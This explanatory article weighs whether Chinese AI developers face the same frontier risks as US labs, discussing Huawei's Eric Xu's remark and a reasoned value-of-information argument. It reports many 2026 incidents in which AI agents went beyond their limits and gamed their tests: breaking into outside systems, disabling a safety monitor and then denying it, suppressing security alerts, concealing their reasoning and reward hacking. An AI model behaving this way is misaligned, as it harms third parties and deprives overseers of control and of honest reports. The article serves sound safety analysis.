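# Do Chinese AI developers face the same frontier safety risks as US laboratories?

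## What frontier safety risks are, and what US laboratories reported in 2026

Frontier safety risks are the severe harms that may result from the most capable AI models. Developers and governments worry mainly about models that help people carry out cyber or biological attacks, and about loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. During 2026 the leading American laboratories disclosed a series of incidents in which their own systems broke into other organisations' computers or weakened the tools meant to supervise them. In September Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, suggested that Chinese developers may not even be able to see such risks.

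### Models, capabilities and propensities

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of the 2026 incidents involved agents, which CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes as systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks more independently than chatbots.

Loss of control can cause harm that no person intended, unlike an attack that someone carries out with a model's help. A United Nations scientific panel on AI used the term fairly narrowly in its first report, in September. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the panel meant a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Many people use the phrase more broadly, for any episode in which an agent goes beyond its instructions. A related worry is recursive self-improvement, in which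 AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* notes that nobody has achieved this without human involvement, though Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026.

A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model can do. In mid-October OpenAI set an unreleased cybersecurity model to work on Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. According to The Indian Express (*OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws*, 2026), the system produced 948 working attacks, each of which could give an ordinary user of a machine complete control over it, for about $1.2 million in computing charges. The model did what OpenAI asked, and the same system drafted repairs, but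 the danger is that someone else could ask such a model for attacks they intend to use.

A propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted. Anthropic measured one in a test named Siren, which it published on 24 November. Its researchers gave six Claude models routine tasks inside deliberately weakened sandboxes (closed environments for running software) and placed useful material outside the permitted area. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 improperly used such material in 25.8 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 per cent, and the newest models in between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent. The models ran without the safeguards of the released products, so the figures do not estimate everyday behaviour. They do suggest that a developer can use training to reduce a bad propensity from one version to the next without making the model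 less able. A Chinese model could therefore match an American one in skill and behave better or much worse.

Compute means chips and processing time. Developers use training compute to make a model, most of it before anyone uses the result, and inference compute to run the finished model. A laboratory can often get a better answer by using more inference compute on a single task, either by letting the model reason for longer or by running many copies at once.

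An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can inspect the model and use it for defence, but the developer can't recall released copies, and anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards.

### The developers

Four American companies matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes Muse.

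The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* highlights four Chinese developers. DeepSeek unsettled stock markets in January 2025 with R1, a model that cost less than comparable American ones, and previewed its V4 in April 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 in the summer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, and the e-commerce group Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July. Two other large companies, Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, and Xiaomi, best known for its phones, also belong in the comparison. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of AI chips, which matters because US-led restrictions keep the most advanced foreign chips out of the country.

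Chinese developers have increasingly promoted open-weight models, as CNA observes, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models to themselves.

### The summer incidents

Between 11 and 13 July, agents running inside OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, an American company whose platform hosts open-source models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI (2026) concluded that they were trying to get the test's answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals so that it could find out the most they could do, an effort researchers call elicitation.

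Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about its agents only on 19 July. OpenAI staff connected the two events the next day, and the company admitted responsibility on 21 July. CNA reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, for part of its investigation after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

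OpenAI published the fullest account five weeks later, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. The break-in happened during testing, but the behaviour behind it began in training on 12 May, when agents that were supposed to work alone started leaving messages for one another. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what it meant, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

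OpenAI traced the behaviour to four propensities: cheating to obtain a reward, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to take on other agents' goals. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. The agents' persistence showed in their focus on those 198, which made up 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed among themselves. Agents working with very large amounts of inference compute did most of the damage, and their efforts did not improve their scores.

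Most of this account rests on OpenAI's own records. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable capabilities. OpenAI is an interested party, but its forecast is one of the few statements by a US laboratory that bear directly on Chinese developers.

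Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the incident was a loss of control, and told a conference in November that the agents had taken over "a big chunk" of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. The case is less clear by the UN panel's definition. The agents acted for days in ways nobody at OpenAI wanted, but staff were able to start shutting the test runs down once they understood what was going on.

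OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six, all tests of hacking skill, in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest was in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, also reports that the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

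Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), because it had told the models that they were inside a simulation. That seems fair for much of what happened, but less so for Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, which kept attacking one company after its written reasoning had identified the target as real. The newest model stopped at that point. Anthropic warns against reading much into this difference, because three incidents are not a controlled experiment.

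In early August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that an external British safety evaluation had found unauthorised online actions by agents built on both companies' models. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion from its testing, according to KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Anthropic had missed it in the earlier review despite having full access to the records. A week later, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and introduced a formal process for reporting safety problems internally, as Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* says the incidents occurred during the training and evaluation of unreleased models and included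 hidden errors and misused credentials.

### The pauses, and the disclosures of the autumn

OpenAI paused training of its latest models twice. The first pause followed the Hugging Face disclosure. The second became public on 25 September, hours after the company said it was reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, links the second pause to those cases. The article also reports a claim by Transluce, an outside evaluator, that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed that claim.

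Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) instead ties the pause to an incident the previous weekend, and OpenAI's later statements support this account. On 20 September, an internal model in training gained internet access that its task did not allow. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began a review three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic shutdown that staff were relying on did not happen.

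OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and said it had fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

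Two incidents in October occurred during internal deployment, in which laboratories use new models for their own research and programming, often before anyone outside can use them. On 3 October an OpenAI agent doing such work suppressed security alerts, and on 6 October another removed a safety monitor and afterwards wrongly denied doing so. Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes the company saying it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behaviour". OpenAI did not class either incident among its most severe. On 10 October, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reported another incident at Anthropic, whose agents had meddled with government sites during testing.

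In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had made public, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. No court has tested the figure, and it probably includes many episodes that the UN panel would not count. Two days later OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them.

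Less is on record about the other two American companies, Meta and Google. NPR reports that Meta, like Anthropic, has said its systems hacked into places they should not have. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* cites a Reuters finding that Meta's Muse agent had read employees' private messages, which Meta called isolated incidents. The article also mentions an unsanctioned attempt to hack a nonprofit with Google's Gemini agents, but gives few details.

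Some of what the laboratories know may never be published in this form. Also in November, the news site Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had concealed their reasoning or given human monitors misleading explanations. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and that Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage. Outsiders cannot yet check such accounts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since promised four evaluators, including METR and Transluce, what it calls "deep access" to its internal models.

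The public currently learns about harmful actions by AI agents late and in little detail. The security company Manifold Security counted 59 publicly reported incidents of harmful, unintended actions by agents between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

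### Existence, observation and worry

Whether a frontier risk exists, whether anyone can observe it, and whether people worry about it are separate questions, though people who argue about Chinese developers often conflate them. Claude models had been inside other organisations' systems since April 2026, but neither Anthropic nor the victims it first contacted knew until late July, so the risk existed for three months without being observed. People with access to the same disclosures also differed in how much they worried. In the week of OpenAI's second pause, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were on record in favour of a slowdown, while Condon reports that President Trump considered fears about AI overblown.

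Xu's remark is about what has been observed, which is a separate question from whether Chinese models are dangerous. The distinction matters most when a company has published nothing. Outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory that reports no incidents has models that don't behave this way, never searched its records as Anthropic did in July, or searched and didn't publish the results.

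## The view that only the laboratories with the most compute can see the risks

Eric Xu made his remark on 17 September 2026 at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai. A reporter had asked him what Huawei thought of calls for pacing, which means limiting the speed of frontier development so that safeguards can keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published an essay calling for pacing five days earlier.

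### What Xu said, and how the press reported it

The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that carried Reuters' report, quotes Xu as saying that American developers have so much computing power that "maybe only they themselves know where they are". He said the Americans might be able to sense a kind of risk that people and model developers in China cannot, and that "maybe" Chinese developers needed to "speed up their pace to the level that they could also feel the risks". He also said "we need to strike a balance between driving AI development and managing AI risk".

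Huawei published its own record of the session on 5 October, according to *华为徐直军回应"美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发"* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A longer Chinese transcript had appeared three days earlier in 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). Xu hedges different claims there than in the Reuters report. He says that the Chinese market may have a weaker sense of AI risk than the American one, which is milder than saying that Chinese developers cannot perceive the risk, but he says without hedging that they need to speed up. Reuters also left out his points that Chinese models are mostly open source, so their progress is fairly transparent, and that Chinese developers who caught up might come to feel as the leading American ones do.

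Xu's phrase "need to speed up" may be advice, or it may just mean that Chinese developers will not feel these risks until they get further. Reuters took it as advice, and so did the Chinese-language outlets that repeated it.

Some outlets also dropped the qualifications. On the same evening, the mainland financial site 中财网's *华为徐直军：中国AI尚未感知前沿风险 需加速追赶* (2026) reported as fact that Chinese developers could hardly perceive frontier risks yet. It added that only by feeling the risks could they advance the technology and guard against its dangers, a claim that does not appear in the transcript. IT之家 said in its headline that Chinese models are weaker and therefore need to go faster. In Taiwan, the headline of 聯合新聞網's *避免美維持優勢 華為籲陸加快AI開發步伐* said Huawei wanted to stop the United States from keeping its advantage, a motive Xu had not mentioned in his answer. The Reuters report by Hall, Pan and Baptista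 does describe Chinese researchers and state media alleging that American calls to slow down are meant to preserve that advantage, but they are different people making a different argument.

### Who else accepts the premise

Others share Xu's view that American laboratories see more of the risks. Mint (2026), in an article from the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers at leading Chinese laboratories believe they still trail the Americans by months or more. Some engineers there consider an existential threat distant because the technology is still so immature.

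Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, told the newspaper that because progress is faster in the US, staff at its laboratories "may see more dangerous things than people in Chinese labs". *Huawei's chairman says Chinese AI can't yet see the risks it should fear* (Stan, 2026) correctly presents this as agreement with Xu's premise, but Qian did not say that Chinese laboratories should therefore build faster. She also told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of evaluating what AI does to society, which is a second explanation, unrelated to compute, for why they might see less.

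People in China have still heard of the danger. In the 2025 edition of its AI safety framework, China's internet regulator warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. Officials wrote that without having seen a model do it. If Xu is right, Chinese developers lack first-hand observation of these risks in their own models.

### The argument in steps

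Xu gave a short answer to a reporter, not a formal argument, but his reasoning seems to run as follows.

1. A developer's compute largely determines how capable its models are.
2. Some risks appear only in models above a certain level of capability.
3. Only the people who run such models can observe those risks.
4. Chinese developers' models are still below that level.
5. Chinese developers should therefore speed up until they feel the risks too.

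The first step is broadly fair, although better data and methods can make up for some missing compute. Developers assume it is true when they plan. Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, told the same reporters that six or seven Chinese laboratories would be training models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years. He said that today's largest foundation models have reached about 5 trillion, and that models of the planned size need clusters on the scale of the 256,000-card one Huawei is now testing.

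The summer's incidents give the second step some support. A model that cannot navigate a company's network will not break into it, whatever its inclinations. At OpenAI, the agents with very large amounts of inference compute did most of the damage. But such a threshold applies better to what models can do than to what they are inclined to do. In Anthropic's Siren test, the newest Claude models took forbidden material far less often than Mythos 5. Less capable models can also ignore their instructions, so a developer may be wrong to expect bad behaviour only once its models become more skilled.

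The claim that only those who run the models can observe the risks is the weakest factual step in the argument. Hugging Face caught the July intrusion before OpenAI did, although it had neither OpenAI's compute nor access to the model responsible. Running a model also does not guarantee that anyone will notice an intrusion, since Anthropic missed one of its own even while searching for them. The claim is still partly true. Outsiders noticed the OpenAI agents only because the agents attacked an outsider, and the earlier signs, dating back to May, were visible only inside OpenAI.

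How far Chinese models trail is a question of measurement, but Xu's starting point makes his fourth step harder to defend. If only the American laboratories know how capable their models are, nobody in Shanghai can say how far behind the Chinese models are, or whether the trouble starts at a level within that gap. Outsiders can compare the models that both countries have released, but they cannot compare released Chinese models with the unreleased ones that caused the worst incidents.

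The last step is a recommendation, and it might not be a good idea even if all four factual claims are true. It also assumes that experiencing the risk first-hand is worth the drawbacks, and that there is no way to learn the same thing with fewer drawbacks.

### What "cannot perceive" might mean

One possibility is that Chinese models are still too weak to pose the risk. This is probably closest to what Xu meant, since he spoke of a level that developers have to reach. To support this explanation, testers would have to give Chinese and American models the same tasks, with equal inference compute and equal effort at elicitation, and find that the Chinese models could not carry out serious attacks and did not try to get around their restrictions. The evidence would be stronger if serious attacks and attempts to get around restrictions appeared at about the same level of capability in several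 developers' models. A quick test that found nothing would be very weak evidence.

The risk may also exist in Chinese models whose developers cannot detect it. Some bad behaviour is rare, or appears only in long runs with many agents, and a laboratory with few chips may never do enough runs to come across it. If so, an outside team with more compute should find bad behaviour in a Chinese model that its developer searched for competently and missed. Open weights make this fairly easy to check. They also complicate Xu's contrast between transparent Chinese models and opaque American ones, because anyone with an American laboratory's budget can download a Chinese model and observe things that its developer could not.

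Alternatively, the developers may have the means to find the risks but not have looked. If so, ordinary tests or a search of a company's existing records would turn up cases. For its July search, Anthropic needed stored records and a reason to go through them, not a more capable model. Qian's comment about the culture of evaluation points to this explanation, though she did not say that dangerous behaviour was already there to find.

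These possibilities call for different remedies. A developer that has not looked for the danger should test its models for it. One that lacks the means should put compute into testing or let outsiders test its models, since a bigger training run would use chips that testing needs. If the danger does not exist yet in Chinese models, speeding up development will create it rather than reveal it. A developer does not need a more capable model in any of these cases to find a danger that its present models already have.

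These possibilities may also be true at the same time. A model could be too weak to attack a well-defended company and still tend to exceed its instructions in ways its developer has not checked for. The claim that Chinese developers cannot see the risks would then be true of the first danger but only an excuse for not checking for the second.

### Huawei's interest in the conclusion

Huawei sells the equipment that Chinese developers would need to speed up, so Xu was in effect recommending greater use of his own company's products. He told the reporters that Huawei would begin large-scale supply of its main training system, which uses the Ascend 950DT chip, around the end of the year, and that he expected a great deal of Chinese model training to run on it from 2027.

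Huawei would gain little in the short term because it already cannot make enough equipment to meet demand in China. Xu expects supply and demand to balance worldwide in about 2029, and perhaps later in mainland China, so a sudden rush of orders would mostly lengthen the queue. Huawei would gain over a longer period, from customers who build around its chips and from a government that keeps backing domestic production. The shortage also makes the advice hard to follow, because if compute sets capability, Chinese developers can speed up only as fast as they can get chips.

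A speaker's interest in a claim is a good reason not to take it on trust. Xu said in the same session that, on Huawei's figures, Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in the Chinese market. Lupa.cz's *Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl Nvidie klesá*, citing the market research firm IDC, gives Nvidia 34 per cent and Huawei 28. The two sources may be counting different things or different months, but a reader who saw only Huawei's figures would not know that IDC puts Nvidia ahead.

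A financial interest in chip sales does not make the argument wrong, though. People with no such interest can investigate whether some risks appear only above a certain level of capability and whether Chinese models have reached it, and Qian, who is not selling anything, accepts the premise. Likewise, Amodei's warnings could be correct even though he runs a company that competes with Chinese developers and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

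### Whether an unseen risk is a reason to go faster

Decision theorists would treat the last step as a question about the value of information. Information is valuable only if it might change a decision, and it is worth no more than the improvement in that decision.

Suppose that a set of precautions costs C and completely prevents a larger loss L, and that a developer believes the danger is real with probability p. If it has to decide now, it will choose the smaller of the cost of precautions, C, and the expected loss, p × L. If it could learn the truth first, it would pay for precautions only when the danger was real, at an average cost of p × C. The information is therefore worth the smaller of C and p × L, minus p × C. With precautions costing 10, a possible loss of 200 and a probability of 20 per cent, that comes to 10 − 2, or 8. This value is always less than C, so finding out whether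 precautions are necessary is never worth more than the precautions would cost.

Closing off test environments properly, watching what agents do and searching old records are cheap compared with training a frontier model, so it makes little sense to race to a higher level of capability to learn whether these precautions are needed. A developer that slows down, however, could lose its place in the market, so knowing whether slowing down is really necessary might be very valuable. Xu was answering a question about slowing down, and his reasoning is most sensible there. Even so, the developer would want to get that information early and from the cheapest source.

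The advice does worst on timing. In the following example, the numbers are invented except for two delays taken from actual disclosures. Suppose Chinese models trail American ones by 180 days, and a dangerous behaviour first appears in an American model on day 0. The American laboratory publishes a report on day 70, the median delay in Manifold Security's count of agent incidents. At its present pace, a Chinese developer reaches the same level on day 180, so it has 110 days to read the report and prepare. If it halves its lag, it reaches that level on day 90. It still learns of the behaviour from the report first, but has only 20 days to prepare.

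A laboratory may report an incident months after it begins, or not at all. OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face break-in about 106 days after the behaviour behind it began.

| When the American report appears | Time to prepare with a 180-day lag | Time to prepare with a 90-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| Day 70 | 110 days | 20 days |
| Day 106 | 74 days | None: the developer gets there 16 days before the report |
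| Never | None | None |

The faster developer learns sooner from experience than from reading only when the report is slow or missing. In the middle row, it learns 16 days earlier but loses all 74 days of preparation. If American laboratories publish nothing, developers have no time to prepare at either pace, and the faster one meets the danger 90 days earlier. That case favours Xu's argument most, but it also supports better disclosure. The reports of concealed reasoning in unreleased American models suggest that the case is realistic.

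The example overstates the value of first-hand experience because it assumes that the developer recognises the behaviour on the day it appears. OpenAI took more than two months to understand what its agents were doing, and by then they had broken into another company. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, warned at a forum in Hong Kong in December that a developer may be unable to tell beforehand that its next model will exceed the limits placed on it. If he is right, a developer that speeds up until it sees the risk first-hand has no reliable signal to stop. If it has also published its weights, it cannot recall the copies once it discovers a danger.

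Published reports do have gaps that experience would fill. Most don't fully explain what causes the behavior they describe, and an American report can't establish whether a Chinese developer's model, trained differently, will behave the same way. The developer has to test its own model to find out. It can do this at its current level of capability, and again at each new level, without speeding up development.

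This argument concerns whether unseen risk adds a reason to speed up. Chinese developers also have commercial and national reasons, and they may well go faster whatever anyone concludes about safety. They would then gain the experience as a by-product and could not count it as a benefit of choosing to hurry.

### Whether experience persuades where reports do not

A defender of Xu could answer that the calculation treats reading about an incident as equivalent to experiencing one, although people respond to the two differently. Chinese readers have reason to discount warnings from American competitors, and China's foreign ministry called those warnings "fearmongering". At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful figures with vested interests. An incident inside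 a Chinese laboratory would be much harder to dismiss. OpenAI halted training after its own agents had broken out, and Xu's fuller remarks, that Chinese developers might share the Americans' feelings once they catch up, fit this version of the argument well.

Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the advisory firm Trivium China, thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to open-weight releases, according to the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. But judging by how China handled COVID-19, she also thinks Beijing would keep the details of such an incident secret. The incident might then change the Chinese government's mind without anyone else learning from it.

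There is also evidence that news from abroad can persuade officials that a risk is real. Mint reports that Beijing reacted with alarm when Anthropic released Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically. No Chinese laboratory had a system like it. Beijing then pushed Chinese companies to match the technology, and in August Z.ai said that it had. Officials had taken the danger seriously and concluded that China needed the same capability, and they might well have concluded the same if they had seen the danger at first hand.

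Richard Bian, who runs product operations for Ling, the language model of the Chinese payments company Ant, is another example. He learned of the Hugging Face break-in from outside, like everyone else in China, and discussed it in ChinaTalk's *Why a Chinese AI Lab's Product Lead Thinks AGI is "Inevitable"*. He said it was bound to happen sooner or later and was a sign of progress. He also said he was very pessimistic about where AI is heading, that he "wouldn't call this under control", and that no one could stop or slow down. Bian is only one person, but he seems to believe in the danger without having had an incident of his own. He doubts that anyone can act on it, and an accident at Ant would not obviously change his mind about that.

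US laboratories have not settled the matter through experience either. Within a week of OpenAI resuming training in October, its agents were interfering with the company's monitoring.

If Chinese developers do need to see such behaviour for themselves before they believe it happens, they could start by testing the models they have. They could give their agents the kind of hacking test that went wrong at OpenAI, in an environment with no route to the internet, and watch what the agents do when they cannot solve a task.

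## The view that Chinese developers face the same risks, only months later

DeepSeek has already seen its agents behave this way in training. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, a paper on the company's platform for training and testing agents, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that some agents looked for leaked answers instead of doing their tasks. After engineers restricted what the agents could read, one tried to get around the restriction and crashed a file system.

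People who think Chinese developers face the same risks a few months later would expect reports like this. They agree with Eric Xu that Chinese models trail American ones, but disagree with him that Chinese developers should hurry, because if the same dangers are coming, the delay gives those developers time to prepare.

### Who holds this view

Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, argues in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (The Korea Times) that if agents are inherently riskier than other AI systems, concerning behaviour from Chinese ones is probably only a matter of time. Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents, and the public will try them. She points to the brief craze in China for OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands and open files on its user's computer.

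Thorbecke also cites the DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as a blunt warning. The sentence she refers to, "Agent execution is untrustworthy", is more matter-of-fact in context. It appears in a list of seven things the platform has to handle, just before a point about interrupted training jobs. The engineers were explaining why they needed access controls, which arguably makes the sentence better evidence than a public warning would be.

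Zhang Hongjiang, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also treats the danger as shared by all countries. In Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, he calls the Hugging Face break-in a very important event because nobody had designed the model with malicious intent. He doubts that individual countries or companies will restrain themselves, and says national interests "must yield" where humanity's survival is at risk. Zhang is now a partner at a Chinese venture capital firm, so he has no obvious financial reason to want slower development.

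Some Chinese officials talk about the risk in similar terms. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that Wang Lihong, of China's internet regulator, told a press conference on 1 September that incidents at several technology companies had shown that advanced models might escape control. She did not call this an American problem, though she accused unnamed countries of "technological hegemony" at the same press conference. Distrust of the United States evidently doesn't prevent an official from believing in the danger.

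### Why a lag would only delay the risk

The argument depends on how developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, as Huang and colleagues describe it, a model attempts a task inside a sandbox, where it can run commands and edit files. A program then scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The program often checks only the result, so an agent that finds an existing answer may score as well as one that works it out. Training then encourages agents to look for existing answers. Researchers call this reward hacking.

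None of this depends on the developer's nationality. OpenAI blamed the July break-in partly on agents that cheated to obtain a reward, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's agents frequently attempt reward hacking. Developers in the two countries also share some tools. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash to work inside several versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and some Chinese developers have reportedly trained models on the outputs of American ones.

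A model's capability then determines how much damage the behaviour does. *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Straits Times article carrying a Reuters review of more than 200 documents, quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research as saying, "These are the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems". He did not think the Chinese examples were particularly dangerous yet, but he expected agents to misbehave more competently as they improve.

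Mallen's version is more convincing than the claim that everything happens later in China. A propensity for bad behaviour can appear in Chinese models at the same time as in American ones, or earlier, even if it has serious consequences only once models are more capable. Reuters found that some of the Chinese warning signs predated the publicly disclosed American break-ins. A developer that starts looking for bad behaviour only after the lag has passed could already have missed it.

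Estimates of the lag suggest roughly when the prediction would come true. Officials from China's internet regulator told a foreign diplomat in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was three to six months behind its leading American rivals, according to the same Reuters report. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* cites an estimate by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, that the American lead is six to nine months. Counted from the break-in on 11 July, these lags suggest that a Chinese model as capable as the one responsible would arrive between October 2026 and April 2027. It would probably arrive later, because OpenAI's was an unreleased research model and the estimates seem to compare released ones. It could also arrive sooner if Chinese developers have better models than the ones they release. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Axios that the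 Chinese might well have very good models that they keep private.

Whichever estimate is right, a US lead of at most a year is a poor reason to worry much less about Chinese models than about American ones.

Reuters found no evidence of a Chinese agent escaping to the wider internet by itself, though Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that such an incident might not become public. The nearest known case is much milder. TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* reports that in October Tencent acknowledged "unintended" behaviour by agents on its servers, which had tried more than 2,600 times in 11 days to extract data from Alibaba's map service. A typical task was to find out which entrance to a zoo most visitors use. Tencent was using the agents to evaluate other companies' models and said its own models were not involved.

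The prediction that it is "only a matter of time" is hard to refute without a date. It would look much weaker if Chinese models matched the model responsible for the July break-in and thorough outside testing still found little wrong with them.

The argument also assumes that nobody solves the problem in the meantime. Anthropic's newest models behaved far better than Mythos 5 in its Siren test, and if Chinese developers learned how to get the same improvement, they might avoid the worst of that behaviour. The lag would give them time to learn this, though it would not remove any risk by itself.

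### What developers can do with the time

Chinese researchers and officials have reacted quickly to the American incidents. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, 机器之心's *AI失控能否被提前观测？* (2026) used the break-in to introduce a Tsinghua University team's framework for predicting loss-of-control behaviour. In September the internet regulator oversaw a new edition of China's AI safety framework, which lists agents that acquire permissions for themselves or exploit weaknesses in isolated test environments. Mint's *Chinas AI agents can lie and scheme* cites two people familiar with Chinese laboratories as saying that Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi have been building internal safety-evaluation teams.

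People who do not develop AI can also use the lag. OpenAI's system drafted patches for the Linux flaws it found in October. The lag will have protected people who run Linux machines if they install those patches before a freely available model can find the same flaws.

A warning helps most when a developer can check its own model against it. OpenAI offered something close to this on 22 November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal measurements. 央广网's *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* (2026), an article on the website of China's national radio, reports that he proposed that the industry track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. According to the article, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and models that scored below 0.8 began to show breakthrough abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.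 A Chinese developer could in principle use 0.8 as a warning threshold, but it would need OpenAI's exact method and the same test text. Perplexity as researchers usually define it cannot fall below 1, so OpenAI's figures must be some variant.

The same article relays news that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about unreleased models. This gives Chinese developers a reason for caution but no specific risk to test for. Chinese researchers also cannot easily study the strongest American models themselves. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. It later lifted the controls on Fable, but The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* reported in July that only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos.

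Official channels may also work too late to help. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but Thorbecke objects that governments would use it only after something had gone wrong. She recalls that Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon dispute, and she would rather let companies and researchers talk directly. In *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (2026), Zheng Youde describes an American proposal for joint working groups to exchange testing experience, and to share research on controlling models where the safety benefit clearly outweighs the risk of spreading capabilities. Knowing how Anthropic reduced the bad behaviour in Siren would help a Chinese developer more than an official report of the next break-in.

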